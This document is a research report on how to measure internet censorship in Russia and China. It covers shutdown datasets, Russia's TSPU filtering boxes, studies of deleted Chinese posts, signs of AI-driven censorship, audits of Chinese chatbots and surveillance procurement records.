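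Outage monitors run a simpler test of whether a network is online at all. Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), at Georgia Tech, combines three signals of connectivity. Cloudflare Radar shows sudden falls in traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. These data don't show the cause of a disruption, which could be a government order or a cut cable.

The campaign group Access Now counts a disruption as a shutdown only when official statements or informed insiders link it to a deliberate act. *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) compared the sources for Russia and found that IODA records roughly 100 times as many events as Access Now, even after excluding outages of two hours or less. IODA's figure includes accidents, and Access Now's omits shutdowns that nobody could prove, so the true number lies within a very wide range.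 Both counts rise, so the trend is more reliable than either total.

### Where technical records and expert ratings disagree

V-Dem, Freedom House and Access Now all record whether a government shut down the internet in a given year and whether it blocked social media. Their records overlap for 325 combinations of country and year between 2016 and 2020. A V-Dem score counts as a "yes" here unless it corresponds to "never or almost never".

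| Share of the 325 cases | Internet shutdown | Social media block |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources agree | 64% | 58% |
| Only V-Dem reports it | 19% | 14% |
| Only Access Now reports it | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Both expert sources report it, Access Now does not | 9% | 17% |

Access Now rarely reports censorship that both groups of experts missed, so it probably has few false positives. Its omissions are concentrated in places where evidence is hardest to get. Of the 30 shutdowns that only the two expert sources reported, 20 were in North Africa, the Middle East or Central Asia. Both expert sources listed Kazakhstan for 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, but Access Now didn't list it for any of those years.

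V-Dem's extra cases probably include some errors. Its data show an internet shutdown in Venezuela in 2019, when news reports described only the blocking of social media. Experts may also avoid the end of a scale and choose "rarely" for a country where they know of no shutdown. Counting "rarely" as "no" raised agreement between the sources by 6 to 14 percent. In an older comparison of 74 cases from 2007 to 2012, V-Dem was also more likely to report political filtering. It was the only source to do so in 30 percent of cases, while the OpenNet Initiative, which had people review automatic tests, was the only one in 3 percent.

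Access Now is the better source for a donor who makes aid depend on a government's record, because the donor needs evidence that can withstand the government's objections. Campaigners who want to know about the most closed countries will miss less with expert ratings. People trying to get around a block need OONI's daily results, and can check a doubtful result themselves. But OONI was not part of this comparison, and its raw results contain more false alarms and more missed cases than records that people have checked.

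A yearly yes or no from either kind of source is too coarse for early warning, because it counts one evening without mobile internet in one province the same as a year of blackouts. The technical records are more useful in their original form, with dates, networks and methods. Researchers have learned a lot about blocking in Russia from these details.

### From blocking lists to central control

Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, has kept a national list of banned sites since 2012. By 2019 the list contained 132,000 domain names and 324,000 IP addresses, according to Xue and colleagues. Each internet operator chose its own way of enforcing it, so a site blocked for one operator's customers could be open to another's.

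The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 2018, when Roskomnadzor tried to block the messenger Telegram. It blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon's and Google's cloud services and disrupted many unrelated sites, but Telegram kept working. The following year, a "sovereign internet" law required operators to install filtering boxes called "technical means of countering threats" (TSPU, from the Russian initials). These let the regulator filter traffic at its own discretion, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). The boxes, made by the Russian company RDP.RU, sit inside private operators' networks, but Roskomnadzor controls them.

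The first known large-scale use of targeted throttling came on 10 March 2021, when Roskomnadzor announced that it was slowing down Twitter for failing to delete posts. Throttling is hard to detect because the page still loads and users may blame a bad connection. Monitoring platforms at the time tested for blocking and were not equipped to detect throttling.

Activists set up a website that timed the download of one image from Twitter and another from elsewhere. Between 11 March and 19 May, it recorded 34,016 measurements from 401 Russian networks in which Twitter was much slower. To rule out congestion on the route to Twitter's servers, Xue and colleagues recorded an ordinary download from Twitter and replayed it between Russian connections and their own server. They then replayed it with every bit inverted, which kept the size and timing the same but made the content unreadable.

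The scrambled version ran at normal speed, while the original fell to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second. Congestion would have slowed both, so something on the route was inspecting the traffic and slowing it when it contained the name "twitter.com" or "t.co". The researchers found that only these two of the 100,000 most popular domains were throttled. The throttling was nearly identical across operators that had previously censored in different ways, which suggested that a single party controlled it.

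Roskomnadzor had already announced the throttling of Twitter, but the tests revealed a new capacity for central control about a year before the government used it against reporting on the war. Twitter deleted 91 percent of the posts in question, and Roskomnadzor ended the throttling on landlines in May 2021. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) shows that operators began throttling Twitter again on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, and were blocking both Twitter and Facebook by 4 March.

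### How researchers found the boxes

An operator's own filter and a TSPU box may block the same site, so Xue and colleagues looked for behaviour that was the same everywhere. They used home connections in St Petersburg, Moscow and Krasnoyarsk because servers they rented in Russian data centres showed almost no censorship. From each home, they contacted their own machines in the United States and put a banned site's name in the handshake. Those machines had nothing to do with the banned site, so if the connection broke, the name must have triggered a filter on the way.

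The filters of two operators returned block pages for 1,302 and 3,943 of 10,000 sampled domains that Roskomnadzor had added to its blocklist since January 2022. The TSPU boxes blocked the same 9,655 of those domains on all three connections. They also blocked some sites that a check of the official list would have missed because they were not on it, including Google's app store and news service.

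Every packet carries a counter that limits how many machines it can pass through, and the researchers used this to locate the boxes. They sent banned names with the counter set to one, two, three and so on. If a packet limited to two machines caused no reaction but one limited to three did, the box lay between the second and third machines. All three homes had a box within the first three steps. Boxes this close to users are also well placed for surveillance of individuals.

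They then found a way to count TSPU boxes from abroad. Large packets can travel in fragments, and a TSPU box accepts up to 45 fragments of one packet but discards them all if there are more. Common limits elsewhere are 24, 64 and 250. In April 2022 the researchers sent harmless packets in 45 and in 46 fragments to about four million internet-facing ports on Russian machines. Just over one million, in 650 networks, responded to 45 fragments but not to 46. In a sample of a million American machines, 0.7 percent behaved this way. If the same share of the Russian ports did so without a TSPU box, they would account for about 28,000 of the million. The method also misses boxes that handle only outgoing traffic, so the researchers treat their count as a lower bound.

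Unusually, this test measures blocking capacity without a leaked contract. Researchers can identify a box by how it handles harmless packets, even if it has never blocked anything, so no volunteer has to request a banned page. If researchers had known the fingerprint in 2020, they could have tracked the installation network by network before Russia throttled Twitter. The test would also help in other countries that copied the design, if their boxes had an equally distinctive flaw. But a software change can make the same boxes much better at censoring without changing how many the test counts.

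### Shutdowns, permitted sites and Max

Since 2022 the Russian authorities have moved from blocking individual sites to cutting connections. *The Great Russian Firewall*, from the Warsaw research centre OSW, describes 2024 and 2025 as a qualitative shift because shutdowns became regular. D'Ortona and colleagues find significant increases in the outages IODA recorded in those two years. The anomaly rates OONI measures for websites and messaging apps have climbed since 2022.

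In February 2026 the lower house of parliament approved a bill that lets the Federal Security Service (FSB) demand that operators shut down mobile communications. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) reports that an amendment changed "requests" to "demands" and removed security threats as a precondition. *Russia's Involuntary Digital Detox* (Donahue, 2026) reports a three-week mobile blackout in Moscow in March. A resident of Rostov-on-Don told Mediazona that shutdowns used to begin at seven or eight in the evening but now started as early as four in the afternoon.

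During some blackouts the TSPU boxes let through only sites on a permitted list, such as government pages and the services of cooperative companies. The old system blocked only listed sites and let everything else through. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through a server abroad, are useless during these blackouts because, as the International Press Institute (IPI) says, they cannot get around "a non-existent internet connection".

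Lists of permitted sites also interfere with measurement. A phone that can reach only approved Russian sites cannot reach OONI's servers, so the strictest censorship may appear as missing data while it is in force. IODA may not detect it either, because a network that still carries permitted traffic is not offline. A sudden drop in tests from a region is therefore worth recording as a possible sign of this censorship.

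The authorities have meanwhile restricted the main foreign messengers. Telegram, which survived the 2018 attempt to block it, is now out of reach for most Russian users without a VPN or another workaround. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) describes the blocking as a way to coerce people into using a state-approved application. That application is Max, a state-controlled messenger, and Donahue also thinks moving users to it is the likely reason for the block.

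### Whether the tests could reveal AI

Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (November 2026) reported that Roskomnadzor had built a machine-learning filter for 2.27 billion rubles, based on a planning document that the magazine Forbes Russia had obtained. A Russian-made model runs on the regulator's own infrastructure and supplements the TSPU boxes, but the document gives no further details. Forbes Russia had reported the plan early in the year, which gave some months' notice that no network test could have given.

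Specialists who spoke to Forbes Russia suggested that the model might look at packet size, packet timing, session length and server characteristics, according to the regional news site Псковская Лента Новостей in *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ для блокировки интернет-трафика, потратив более 2 млрд рублей*. These features remain visible when the content is encrypted. For example, the timing of packets in a VPN carrying a video call may differ from that of ordinary web browsing.

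Russia's planned spending on internet filtering has grown by much more than the cost of the AI system. Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026) reports a plan to spend nearly 60 billion rubles over the next three years, up from 32 billion in an earlier plan for the same period. The AI system cost the equivalent of about 4 percent of the new total. If censorship becomes more effective in 2027, the rest of the spending is an obvious alternative explanation to AI.

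Four changes in the test data might nevertheless point to machine learning, and each has an ordinary explanation as well.

| What testers might see | How AI could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| New circumvention tools stop working sooner after release | A model recognises their traffic from a few examples | More engineers, or a popular tool that everybody sets up the same way |
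| Tools fail although the names and addresses they use are on no list | A model recognises packet sizes and timing | A hand-written rule about packet sizes and timing |
| Unrelated apps break | A model mistakes them for VPNs | Bans on shared addresses, or trials of other equipment |
| Blocking succeeds on some connections and fails on others | A model scores each connection separately | Fewer boxes on some routes, or overloaded ones |

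The speed of blocking is the sign most easily mistaken for evidence of AI. *Access Denied* (2026), by ACF, the foundation that Alexei Navalny started, explains how circumvention methods get blocked without referring to AI. A method becomes vulnerable once it is uniform, visible and widely reused, because engineers then need to find only one pattern to stop thousands of users. A tool that spreads faster than its predecessors will also attract attention sooner.

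VPNs could fail for several other reasons in 2026. From 15 April Russian companies had to block visitors who used them, and in the summer the authorities barred Russian hosting providers from serving them. Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs* adds that the digital ministry is considering a cap on each user's foreign traffic, probably identified by IP address. A cap would badly hurt VPN users even if the censors could not recognise VPN traffic. A simple count of VPN failures is therefore almost no evidence about machine learning.

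Researchers could get better evidence from a controlled test in which they set up two versions of a new tool, publish one, and use the other privately from a handful of connections. Engineers who read forums and app stores would find the public version first, while a model that examines traffic could find both. If the private version failed within days, and an ordinary encrypted connection to the same server kept working, the filter must have detected something in the traffic. Researchers would still need to rule out an older method, in which a script connects to suspicious servers and checks how they respond.

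The boundary between blocked and permitted traffic is a second clue. In March 2022, TSPU boxes began to block QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic. They targeted it by traffic pattern, using three fixed conditions and no machine learning. Xue and colleagues found that the boxes blocked packets sent to port 443 with at least 1,001 bytes of content and the marker of QUIC version 1. Packets with 1,000 bytes got through, as did other versions of the protocol.

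A trained model would probably block traffic in a less regular pattern than hand-written rules. If it used packet size together with timing and session length, the size at which blocking began would shift when testers changed the timing. Researchers could vary one feature at a time over thousands of connections to their own servers and map where blocking starts. An irregular boundary that moved every few weeks would be hard to explain by hand-written rules, but it would not prove that a model was in use, because engineers can also write rules that combine conditions and update them as often as they like.

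Mistaken blocks can also help identify the blocking method. When Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018, the services it blocked by accident shared IP addresses with Telegram. A model that classifies traffic would instead mistakenly block services whose traffic patterns resemble the target's, which might include a video-conferencing app or a company's private network on an unrelated server. Experts who commented on an October 2026 proposal to find VPNs with AI warned of such errors, especially in the early stages. But Human Rights Watch (2025) had already attributed failed bank payments and broken taxi apps to experiments with censorship technology, more than a year before news of the finished AI filter. A baseline of mistaken blocks from before 2026 is therefore essential for judging whether later ones are a sign of AI filtering.

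Uneven blocking is the weakest of the four signs because it can have an ordinary technical cause. In the 2022 tests, one operator's connection let through up to 2.2 percent of the requests that should have triggered a block, while the other two let through less than 0.3 percent. Traffic on those two passed through more than one blocking device, so a request escaped only if all of them failed.

Announcements cannot establish whether AI is responsible for the blocking either. The October proposal aimed to identify and block up to 95 percent of VPN services, but Oren (2026), in *Russia Considers AI-Powered VPN Crackdown as Internet Censorship Deepens*, reports that it is missing from the latest draft of the national AI plan. The best evidence would be a dated document followed soon afterwards by a change in the boundary test results on home connections behind TSPU boxes, but not in data centres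 without them. Even then, the comparison would show only that the boxes had changed, and the document would be the only evidence that a model was responsible.

### What network tests cannot see

All of these methods measure traffic between a user and a service, so they cannot detect what happens on the service itself. If a Russian social network deletes a call to protest, the volunteer's phone still finds the address, connects, completes the handshake and receives a page, so the result is "OK". Max would also pass every test of this kind, because the state has no need to block a messenger it controls. A connection test cannot show who reads the messages.

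Automated searches for banned content are equally invisible. In 2023 Roskomnadzor's radio-frequency centre began using Oculus, a system that searches images and videos for prohibited material, including calls to unauthorised protests. Documents leaked from the regulator in 2022 describe staff compiling reports on critics and on the public mood. In April 2024, according to Meduza, the newspaper Kommersant reported that Roskomnadzor also planned to use AI to maintain its registry of banned information. These systems may matter more for early warning than the traffic filter, because they examine what people say and can lead officials to a particular person.

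Automated searching may leave an indirect trace in the registry. Roskomnadzor lets the public look up only one entry at a time, but a leaked copy of the list that operators receive goes back to 2012, and researchers found it practically identical to officially signed samples. For political pages with a publication date, one could measure how many days passed before the regulator listed them, including in the years before Oculus. Suppose the typical delay fell from 40 days in 2021 to two in 2025, and fell most for images, which are laborious to search by hand. This would suggest that the regulator had automated its searches.

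A larger staff could also shorten the delay, so the measure would need figures on how many people search. It would miss every post that a platform removes, at the regulator's request or on its own initiative, before anyone adds it to the list. To study those posts, researchers have to save them before they disappear.

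## Deleted posts and censored chatbots in China

Researchers study censorship by saving posts before censors delete them, and the best-studied case is China's social media. A program downloads new posts as they appear, revisits each address repeatedly, and records which posts have disappeared and when. The early studies are a useful baseline because they describe censorship when people still did most of the reading.

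### What the censors deleted

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built such a system for 1,382 Chinese websites. In the first half of 2011, they collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 chosen topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and drew 127,283 at random for closer study. Many sites replaced deleted posts with a notice, so the researchers could easily tell a deletion from a server fault.

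Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts. The sensitivity of the topic made surprisingly little difference, with censors removing 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16 percent on the least sensitive. The type of offline event being discussed mattered more. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, traced each to an event, and compared the share of posts deleted inside the burst with the share deleted outside it. For events with "collective action potential", such as protests or the arrest of someone who had organised them, the share deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher inside the burst. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

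After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation caused a rush on shops in Zhejiang province. This was one of the most heavily censored events, although it was not political. Censors also deleted local posts supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed. King and colleagues concluded that the censors tolerated even harsh criticism but acted against whatever might bring people together outside the government's control.

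The program could save only published posts, so it missed any that a site blocked before publication. To include these, King, Pan and Roberts submitted their own posts for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts by hand about events in the news between April and July 2013. The posts covered protests and ordinary policy, with some supporting and some criticising the government on each event. The team assigned posts to accounts at random and used the same keywords in the posts they compared.

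Writing about a protest or a similar event raised a post's chance of being censored by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or opposed the government made no measurable difference. The experiment also found that 66 of the 100 sites used automatic review, which held back 40 percent of all submissions. Of those held back, 63 percent never appeared.

The automatic layer relied on keywords and performed poorly. It was slightly more likely to hold posts that favoured the government. For example, posts praising a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than posts attacking the policy. Human readers then corrected the errors, which is why the final pattern of censorship looked so consistent.

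### Recovering the keyword lists

King and colleagues worked out many of the keywords, including "masses", "go on the streets" and "Xinjiang", by looking for words that were common in held posts and rare in the others. They checked these against a software supplier's list from April 2013, which they could access because they had set up their own social media site in China. The supplier's list included every keyword they had inferred about earlier events.

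The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has recovered lists of censored terms more directly, from chat apps that filter messages on the user's own device. These apps must contain or download the list, so researchers can extract and decrypt it. If they repeat this every day, they learn when the censor added each term. The method fails when an app sends messages to a server for checking, because the list never reaches the device.

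A language model may not need a list of banned phrases to censor text. If the list in an app stopped growing while the app kept blocking newly invented phrases, its operator would probably have switched to a different method. This sign is fairly specific to AI, although the operator might only have moved the list to a server.

### Whether the censors tolerate criticism

Later work has weakened the claim that criticism is safe from censorship. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) points out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns that asked the public to comment on draft policies. Leaving up criticism that the government requested is weak evidence that it tolerates uninvited criticism. The objection applies less to the 2014 experiment, where critical and supportive posts were censored at similar rates even when they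 were about protests, a subject on which the government does not ask for public comment.

Censorship also depends on what is being criticized. In *Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) ran a survey experiment with Chinese media professionals, who regularly receive the censors' guidelines. Challenges to the Party's right to rule made censorship more intense, while complaints about the government's performance did not. The experiment concerns professional news before publication, so it does not directly contradict results from social media. But Talgatova also lists several studies, in China and elsewhere, in which regimes censored political criticism that did not call for action. The safest reading is that Chinese censors prioritized suppressing collective action and tolerated some complaints, but not attacks on one-party rule.

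King and colleagues suggested that censors made one decision about a whole event because people would disagree too often about whether a single post might lead to a protest. A language model can apply the same description of what to delete to every post. If a platform started using one, deletions within an event could become more selective, so that calls to gather disappeared while condolences and jokes stayed up. Researchers could test for this early warning by having people rate how likely each saved post from a burst is to lead to a protest, then measuring how well the ratings predict deletion. The ratings should predict little for posts from 2011, when censors tried to remove everything about an event.

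If AI makes it easier for censors to read large numbers of posts, they could also delete more criticism of all kinds. That increase would be easier to notice than greater selectivity, but it would be weaker evidence of AI's influence, since an order from Beijing could have the same effect.

### Fabricated posts

Governments also add posts. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district with about 468,000 residents. The emails contained 43,757 posts that people had written on the government's behalf in 2013 and 2014. Government agencies had contributed 99.3 percent of the posts, although the writers were popularly believed to be ordinary citizens who earned 50 cents a post for arguing with critics. A random sample of 200 posts contained no such arguments.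 About 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts, some just after riots or bombings, which suggests that the aim was to change the subject.

The study's best-known figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year across China, comes from a chain of estimates:

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from a single year. They mention 202 accounts that existed only for this work, and the researchers identified 829 more in the district. Multiplying 30,215 by 1,031/202 gives 154,216 posts.
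2. Dividing by the district's estimated number of internet users gives 0.531 posts per user.
3. Applying this rate to the surrounding province, Jiangxi, gives 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi gives 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gives 448 million.

The estimate depends on one district being typical. Its steps are also inconsistent, because the third implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi and the fourth uses 14.68 million. Applying the district's rate to the whole country gives about 328 million. The operation was huge by either estimate, but a later estimate of 500 million would not show that it had grown.

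The researchers looked for signs of automation and found none. As far as they could tell, a particular person had written each post. That makes 2013 a useful baseline for output per author. They identified the dedicated accounts as those that interacted with the district government's page on Weibo, a large microblogging site, and had ten followers or fewer. If such accounts began to publish ten times as much, in varied wording and at all hours, a language model would be a likely explanation. However, the rule worked because officials made little effort to hide, and a model could easily give an account a convincing history.

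### Evidence that software now does the reading

In 2013, King and colleagues thought no known machine learning method came near the accuracy of China's human censors. By late 2025, AI did much of the online censorship and deleted banned material within seconds, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

The study describes a market in censorship tools. Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, so smaller companies buy tools from larger ones to comply. Baidu, best known for its search engine, sells a system that estimates how likely each text, image or video is to break the rules, then blocks it, slows its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. The model is then trained on the reviewers' decisions. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, sells a system that also gives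 users risk scores and can monitor group chats at work.

Much of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, and vendors have an incentive to exaggerate speed and accuracy. The descriptions are good evidence of capacity, because they show that the tools are for sale, but weaker evidence of what happens to an ordinary post. They also mix language models with older classifiers. Ryan and colleagues judge that AI has made the system faster, larger and subtler without transforming it outright.

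Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked 300-gigabyte dataset with 133,000 pieces of content, and prompts telling a model how to classify and rank them. Its 38 categories ranged from sport and culture to politically controversial subjects, and its main purpose seems to have been sorting content related to public opinion. The prompts are more specific evidence than a sales brochure, because a keyword filter has no use for them. But nobody has established who made the dataset, and it does not show whether anyone ever ran the system on live posts.

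European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that a Politburo study session on 28 November embraced AI as a tool for governing the internet. The political direction is clear enough, but there are no repeated outside measurements of AI's use for this purpose.

### Four measurements of censored posts

The older studies suggest measuring how fast posts disappear, how many reworded posts the censors catch, how many harmless posts they remove by mistake, and how many people they employ. Each of the main methods of censorship should produce a different combination of these measurements.

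| | Keyword list | Human readers | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deletion | Seconds | Hours | Seconds |
| Newly invented rewordings | Mostly missed | Mostly caught | Mostly caught |
| Harmless posts removed | Many | Few | Few |
| Staff needed as posts increase | Hardly more | Many more | Slightly more |

The sign specific to AI is that a platform deletes posts within seconds when they disguise their meaning with a phrase nobody has used before. A keyword list works just as fast but would miss a new phrase, while human censors could understand the phrase but would take longer to remove it.

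**Time to deletion.** King and colleagues followed posts on three topics in 2011 and 2012 almost continuously for nine days. Most deletions came within 24 hours, and a few came more than five days after publication. These figures are a baseline from well before chatbots, but repeating the study in the same way would give misleading results. The researchers could save posts before they were deleted because collection was automatic and censorship was manual, an advantage that disappears if deletion takes seconds.

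Suppose a program checks a site every ten minutes, and the site deletes 100 posts a day after they have been up for several hours. The program records all 100 deletions. Then the site installs software that removes 90 of the 100 after 20 seconds. A post that is online for 20 seconds has about a 3 percent chance of being there during a check, so the program records about three of the 90, plus the ten slower deletions. The recorded total drops from 100 to about 13, and censorship seems to have fallen by 87 percent.

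Submitting test posts avoids this, because whoever submits them knows they existed. The measured time should run from submission to the final decision, because a site can also hold a post for hours until someone reads it. In 2013 most sites told users when a post was under review, which let the researchers distinguish slow human refusals from instant automatic ones.

**Rewordings.** Chinese is well suited to disguising sensitive terms. The official slogan "harmonious society" became "river crab", which sounds almost the same, and players of an online game replaced the banned word for freedom with two similar-looking characters that mean "eye field". Ryan and colleagues report that engineers who spoke anonymously to Initium Media, a Chinese-language news outlet, compared the search for new euphemisms to Whac-a-Mole. It would therefore be useful to record how long censors take to start deleting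 posts that use a new euphemism.

**Wrongful deletions** show how a censor reached its catch rate. A censor can catch every disguised post by deleting everything that looks odd, but this would annoy many loyal users. If the catch rate rises while wrongful deletions fall, the censor has become better at telling disguised posts from harmless ones.

**Censors.** While King and colleagues were running their own site, a supplier advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this they estimated that Chinese companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors. A falling ratio of censors to users would suggest automation. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that employers in 2025 still wanted people with "political acumen" and a sense for sensitive news. They also cite research by the Open Technology Fund, an American internet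 freedom organisation, which found that more than 3,000 staffing companies were supplying censors that year.

These figures show that people are still part of the system, but not whether the number of censors per post is rising or falling. Counting the same kind of job advertisement every quarter would show that, but a platform that moved its censors to a staffing company would appear to have dismissed them. The content of the advertisements may be more reliable than their number. If employers stop asking for fast readers and start asking for people to judge borderline cases and correct a model's labels, machines have probably taken over the first reading of posts.

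### A test with 1,000 reworded posts

As an example of how the measurements work together, suppose researchers write 1,000 oddly worded posts. Half are disguised references to a protest already reported in the news. The other half are worded just as oddly but are about harmless subjects, such as how to cook a river crab. In their own laboratory, the researchers run every post through a keyword filter and then through a language model given a one-paragraph description of what to remove.

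| Posts removed | Keyword filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Homophones (of 200) | 50 | 190 |
| Lookalike characters (of 150) | 10 | 135 |
| Allegories and jokes (of 150) | 0 | 105 |
| All disguised posts (of 500) | 60 (12%) | 430 (86%) |
| Harmless posts (of 500) | 40 (8%) | 15 (3%) |

The keyword filter catches some homophones because a censor added them to the list after earlier users invented them, but it catches none of the allegories. Researchers can look for these two patterns on a real platform, where they can't see which method the platform uses.

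They submit one set of posts to the platform in March and a newly written set a year later. The second set must be new because the censors may have learned some phrases from the first. In the first test, 12 percent of the disguised posts and 8 percent of the harmless ones disappear within a minute. A year later, 60 percent of the disguised posts and 4 percent of the harmless ones do. With 500 posts in each group, sampling error is about three percentage points either way for the 12 percent figure and about four for the 60 percent figure, so chance cannot explain the rise.

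A longer keyword list is also a poor explanation, because it would catch more homophones but still miss new allegories, and it would probably delete more harmless posts such as recipes. Extra staff could recognise the allegories but would be unlikely to do so within a minute at four in the morning. A sensible rule would be to report a signal when the share of new allegories deleted within a minute rises by at least 20 percentage points, wrongful deletions do not rise, and a second test a few weeks later gives the same result. This rule would detect any software that judges meaning, including types older than chatbots.

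The test has practical limits. Even in 2013 some sites accepted only users who were in the country or had a local means of contact, and the posts must not expose anyone in China to punishment. A large batch of strange posts from new accounts might attract the censors' attention, so the researchers would have to spread them over many accounts and weeks.

Platforms can also hide a post without deleting it. Ryan and colleagues describe ranking systems that push sensitive posts down the search results or show them only to a restricted audience. The post's link still works, so a deletion study would count it as uncensored. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how many people saw matched pairs of posts, one sensitive and one not, from accounts with similar followings. If deletions fall while this gap in views grows, the platform is still censoring posts, but by hiding them instead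 of deleting them.

### Auditing Chinese chatbots

Chatbot censorship is much easier to test, since anyone with access can ask the questions. An auditor asks the same questions in two languages, adds harmless questions for comparison, and repeats every question several times because the answers vary. The auditor then counts refusals, omissions, and falsehoods. Refusals are obvious, but finding omissions requires a list of facts that a full answer would contain. Falsehoods take the most work, because someone has to check each claim.

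The Chinese state sets refusal rates for chatbots. A national standard from 2025, which Ryan and colleagues describe, requires companies to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of those it should. A companion test set lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" among the violations. A high refusal rate therefore shows that a company follows the standard, and the rate has little room to rise. The 5 percent limit on needless refusals indicates that the regulator wants precise censorship.

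Ryan and colleagues extended the audits to images. They showed Chinese and American models 200 images, including photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and asked what each one meant in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The Chinese models censored more. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL showed the strongest signs of censorship, and when it didn't refuse to answer, it often left out the sensitive details. Most models gave similar answers about Tiananmen in English, but their answers diverged in Chinese.

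The same study shows that omissions are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's image model censored less obviously than Qwen, but it was also weaker and may have failed to identify what the images showed. An auditor can distinguish censorship from a lack of knowledge by first asking the model about something equally obscure but politically harmless. American models were not neutral either. ChatGPT moderated its answers to sensitive images, while Google's Gemini was the most open.

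Audits are most useful for early warning when they compare results from different dates. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, asked successive versions of DeepSeek's R1 model about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. According to Global Voices, the first answered in detail, with a slight official slant. A version from a few months later gave less information and defended Beijing's position more firmly. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone who has kept both versions can put new questions to them years later, which isn't possible with deleted posts.

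Fortune (2026) describes research that trained a model further on text scripted by the Chinese state. After 64,000 such examples, the model's answers described China as democratic, whereas answers from the version without them described it as an autocracy. The researchers could not retrain commercial American models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 percent of the time, where an even split would be 50 percent. Such a difference between languages does not prove that anyone censored the model.

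Anthropic is not subject to the Chinese standard, and the training experiment suggests that the difference may come from the training data. Much of the Chinese text available for training has already been filtered by censors or comes from state media. An audit of a Chinese chatbot therefore needs to measure the language gap in foreign models too. Only the amount by which the Chinese chatbot's gap exceeds theirs can count as evidence of deliberate tuning, and even that excess may reflect a larger share of Chinese text in its training data.

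### Control of people or regulation of products

Most of these audits measure how a product is regulated. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese models refused some questions even on American servers, where users may be outside Beijing's power. The refusal is therefore a property of the model, wherever it runs. Withholding information is a form of censorship, but it does not by itself identify or punish the person who asked.

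The effect of a censored chatbot on a population depends on what else people can read. A chatbot's refusal to discuss a massacre matters more in China, where the state also blocks foreign sites, than in a country where people can easily read about it on open news sites. The effect should grow as people use chatbots in place of search engines. Audits don't measure this effect, because they record what a model answers and not how many people ask. A survey would come closer if it tested whether regular chatbot users know less about censored events than similar people who don't use chatbots.

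Chatbot censorship becomes control of individuals when people face consequences for asking forbidden questions. The 2025 standard already directs companies to make rules for dealing with users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful prompts, including by temporarily suspending their accounts. Baidu reports that it has used its moderation tools to cooperate with the police in more than 100 criminal cases. Those cases concerned fraud and cybercrime, but the tools could be used the same way in political cases.

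The refusal rate would therefore be a weaker warning sign than the number of suspended accounts, the share of suspensions for political questions, and the number of court files that cite a chatbot conversation. The companies hold the suspension figures, and outsiders could estimate them only by risking their own accounts. Court files are public in principle, although Talgatova cites research on how Chinese authorities selectively delete criminal cases from the courts' open database. Researchers who want to find the first conviction that cites a chatbot conversation will have to save court records as they appear, as they did with posts.

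## Purchases, exports and legal limits on surveillance

Purchase records can give earlier warning of repression than court records, which show it only after the police have found someone to punish. A government usually has to buy surveillance equipment before its officials can use it. Suppose the invented city invites bids for its system in January, signs a contract in April, installs the software in July and opens its first files in September. A researcher who finds the invitation in January learns of the system eight months before it produces a file on anyone.

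Purchase records give the most advance warning of systems that take time to build, such as camera networks and filtering equipment. A language model may leave no purchase record, because a government office could pay for a chatbot subscription out of its ordinary software budget or download an open-weight model onto computers it already owns. Most research on purchases concerns face recognition, which needs cameras, so its methods will probably work less well for software that analyzes text.

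### Turning tenders into data

A tender, or invitation to companies to bid for a contract, usually describes what the buyer wants, and a later notice names the winner. ChinaFile, an online magazine from the Asia Society, collected notices that Chinese offices had posted on the government's procurement website between June 2004 and May 2020. Its researchers kept the 76,375 notices that contained a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and came from a buyer on a list of bodies that monitor the public, such as local police. A program then extracted the budget and worked out each buyer's location, down to the village where possible.

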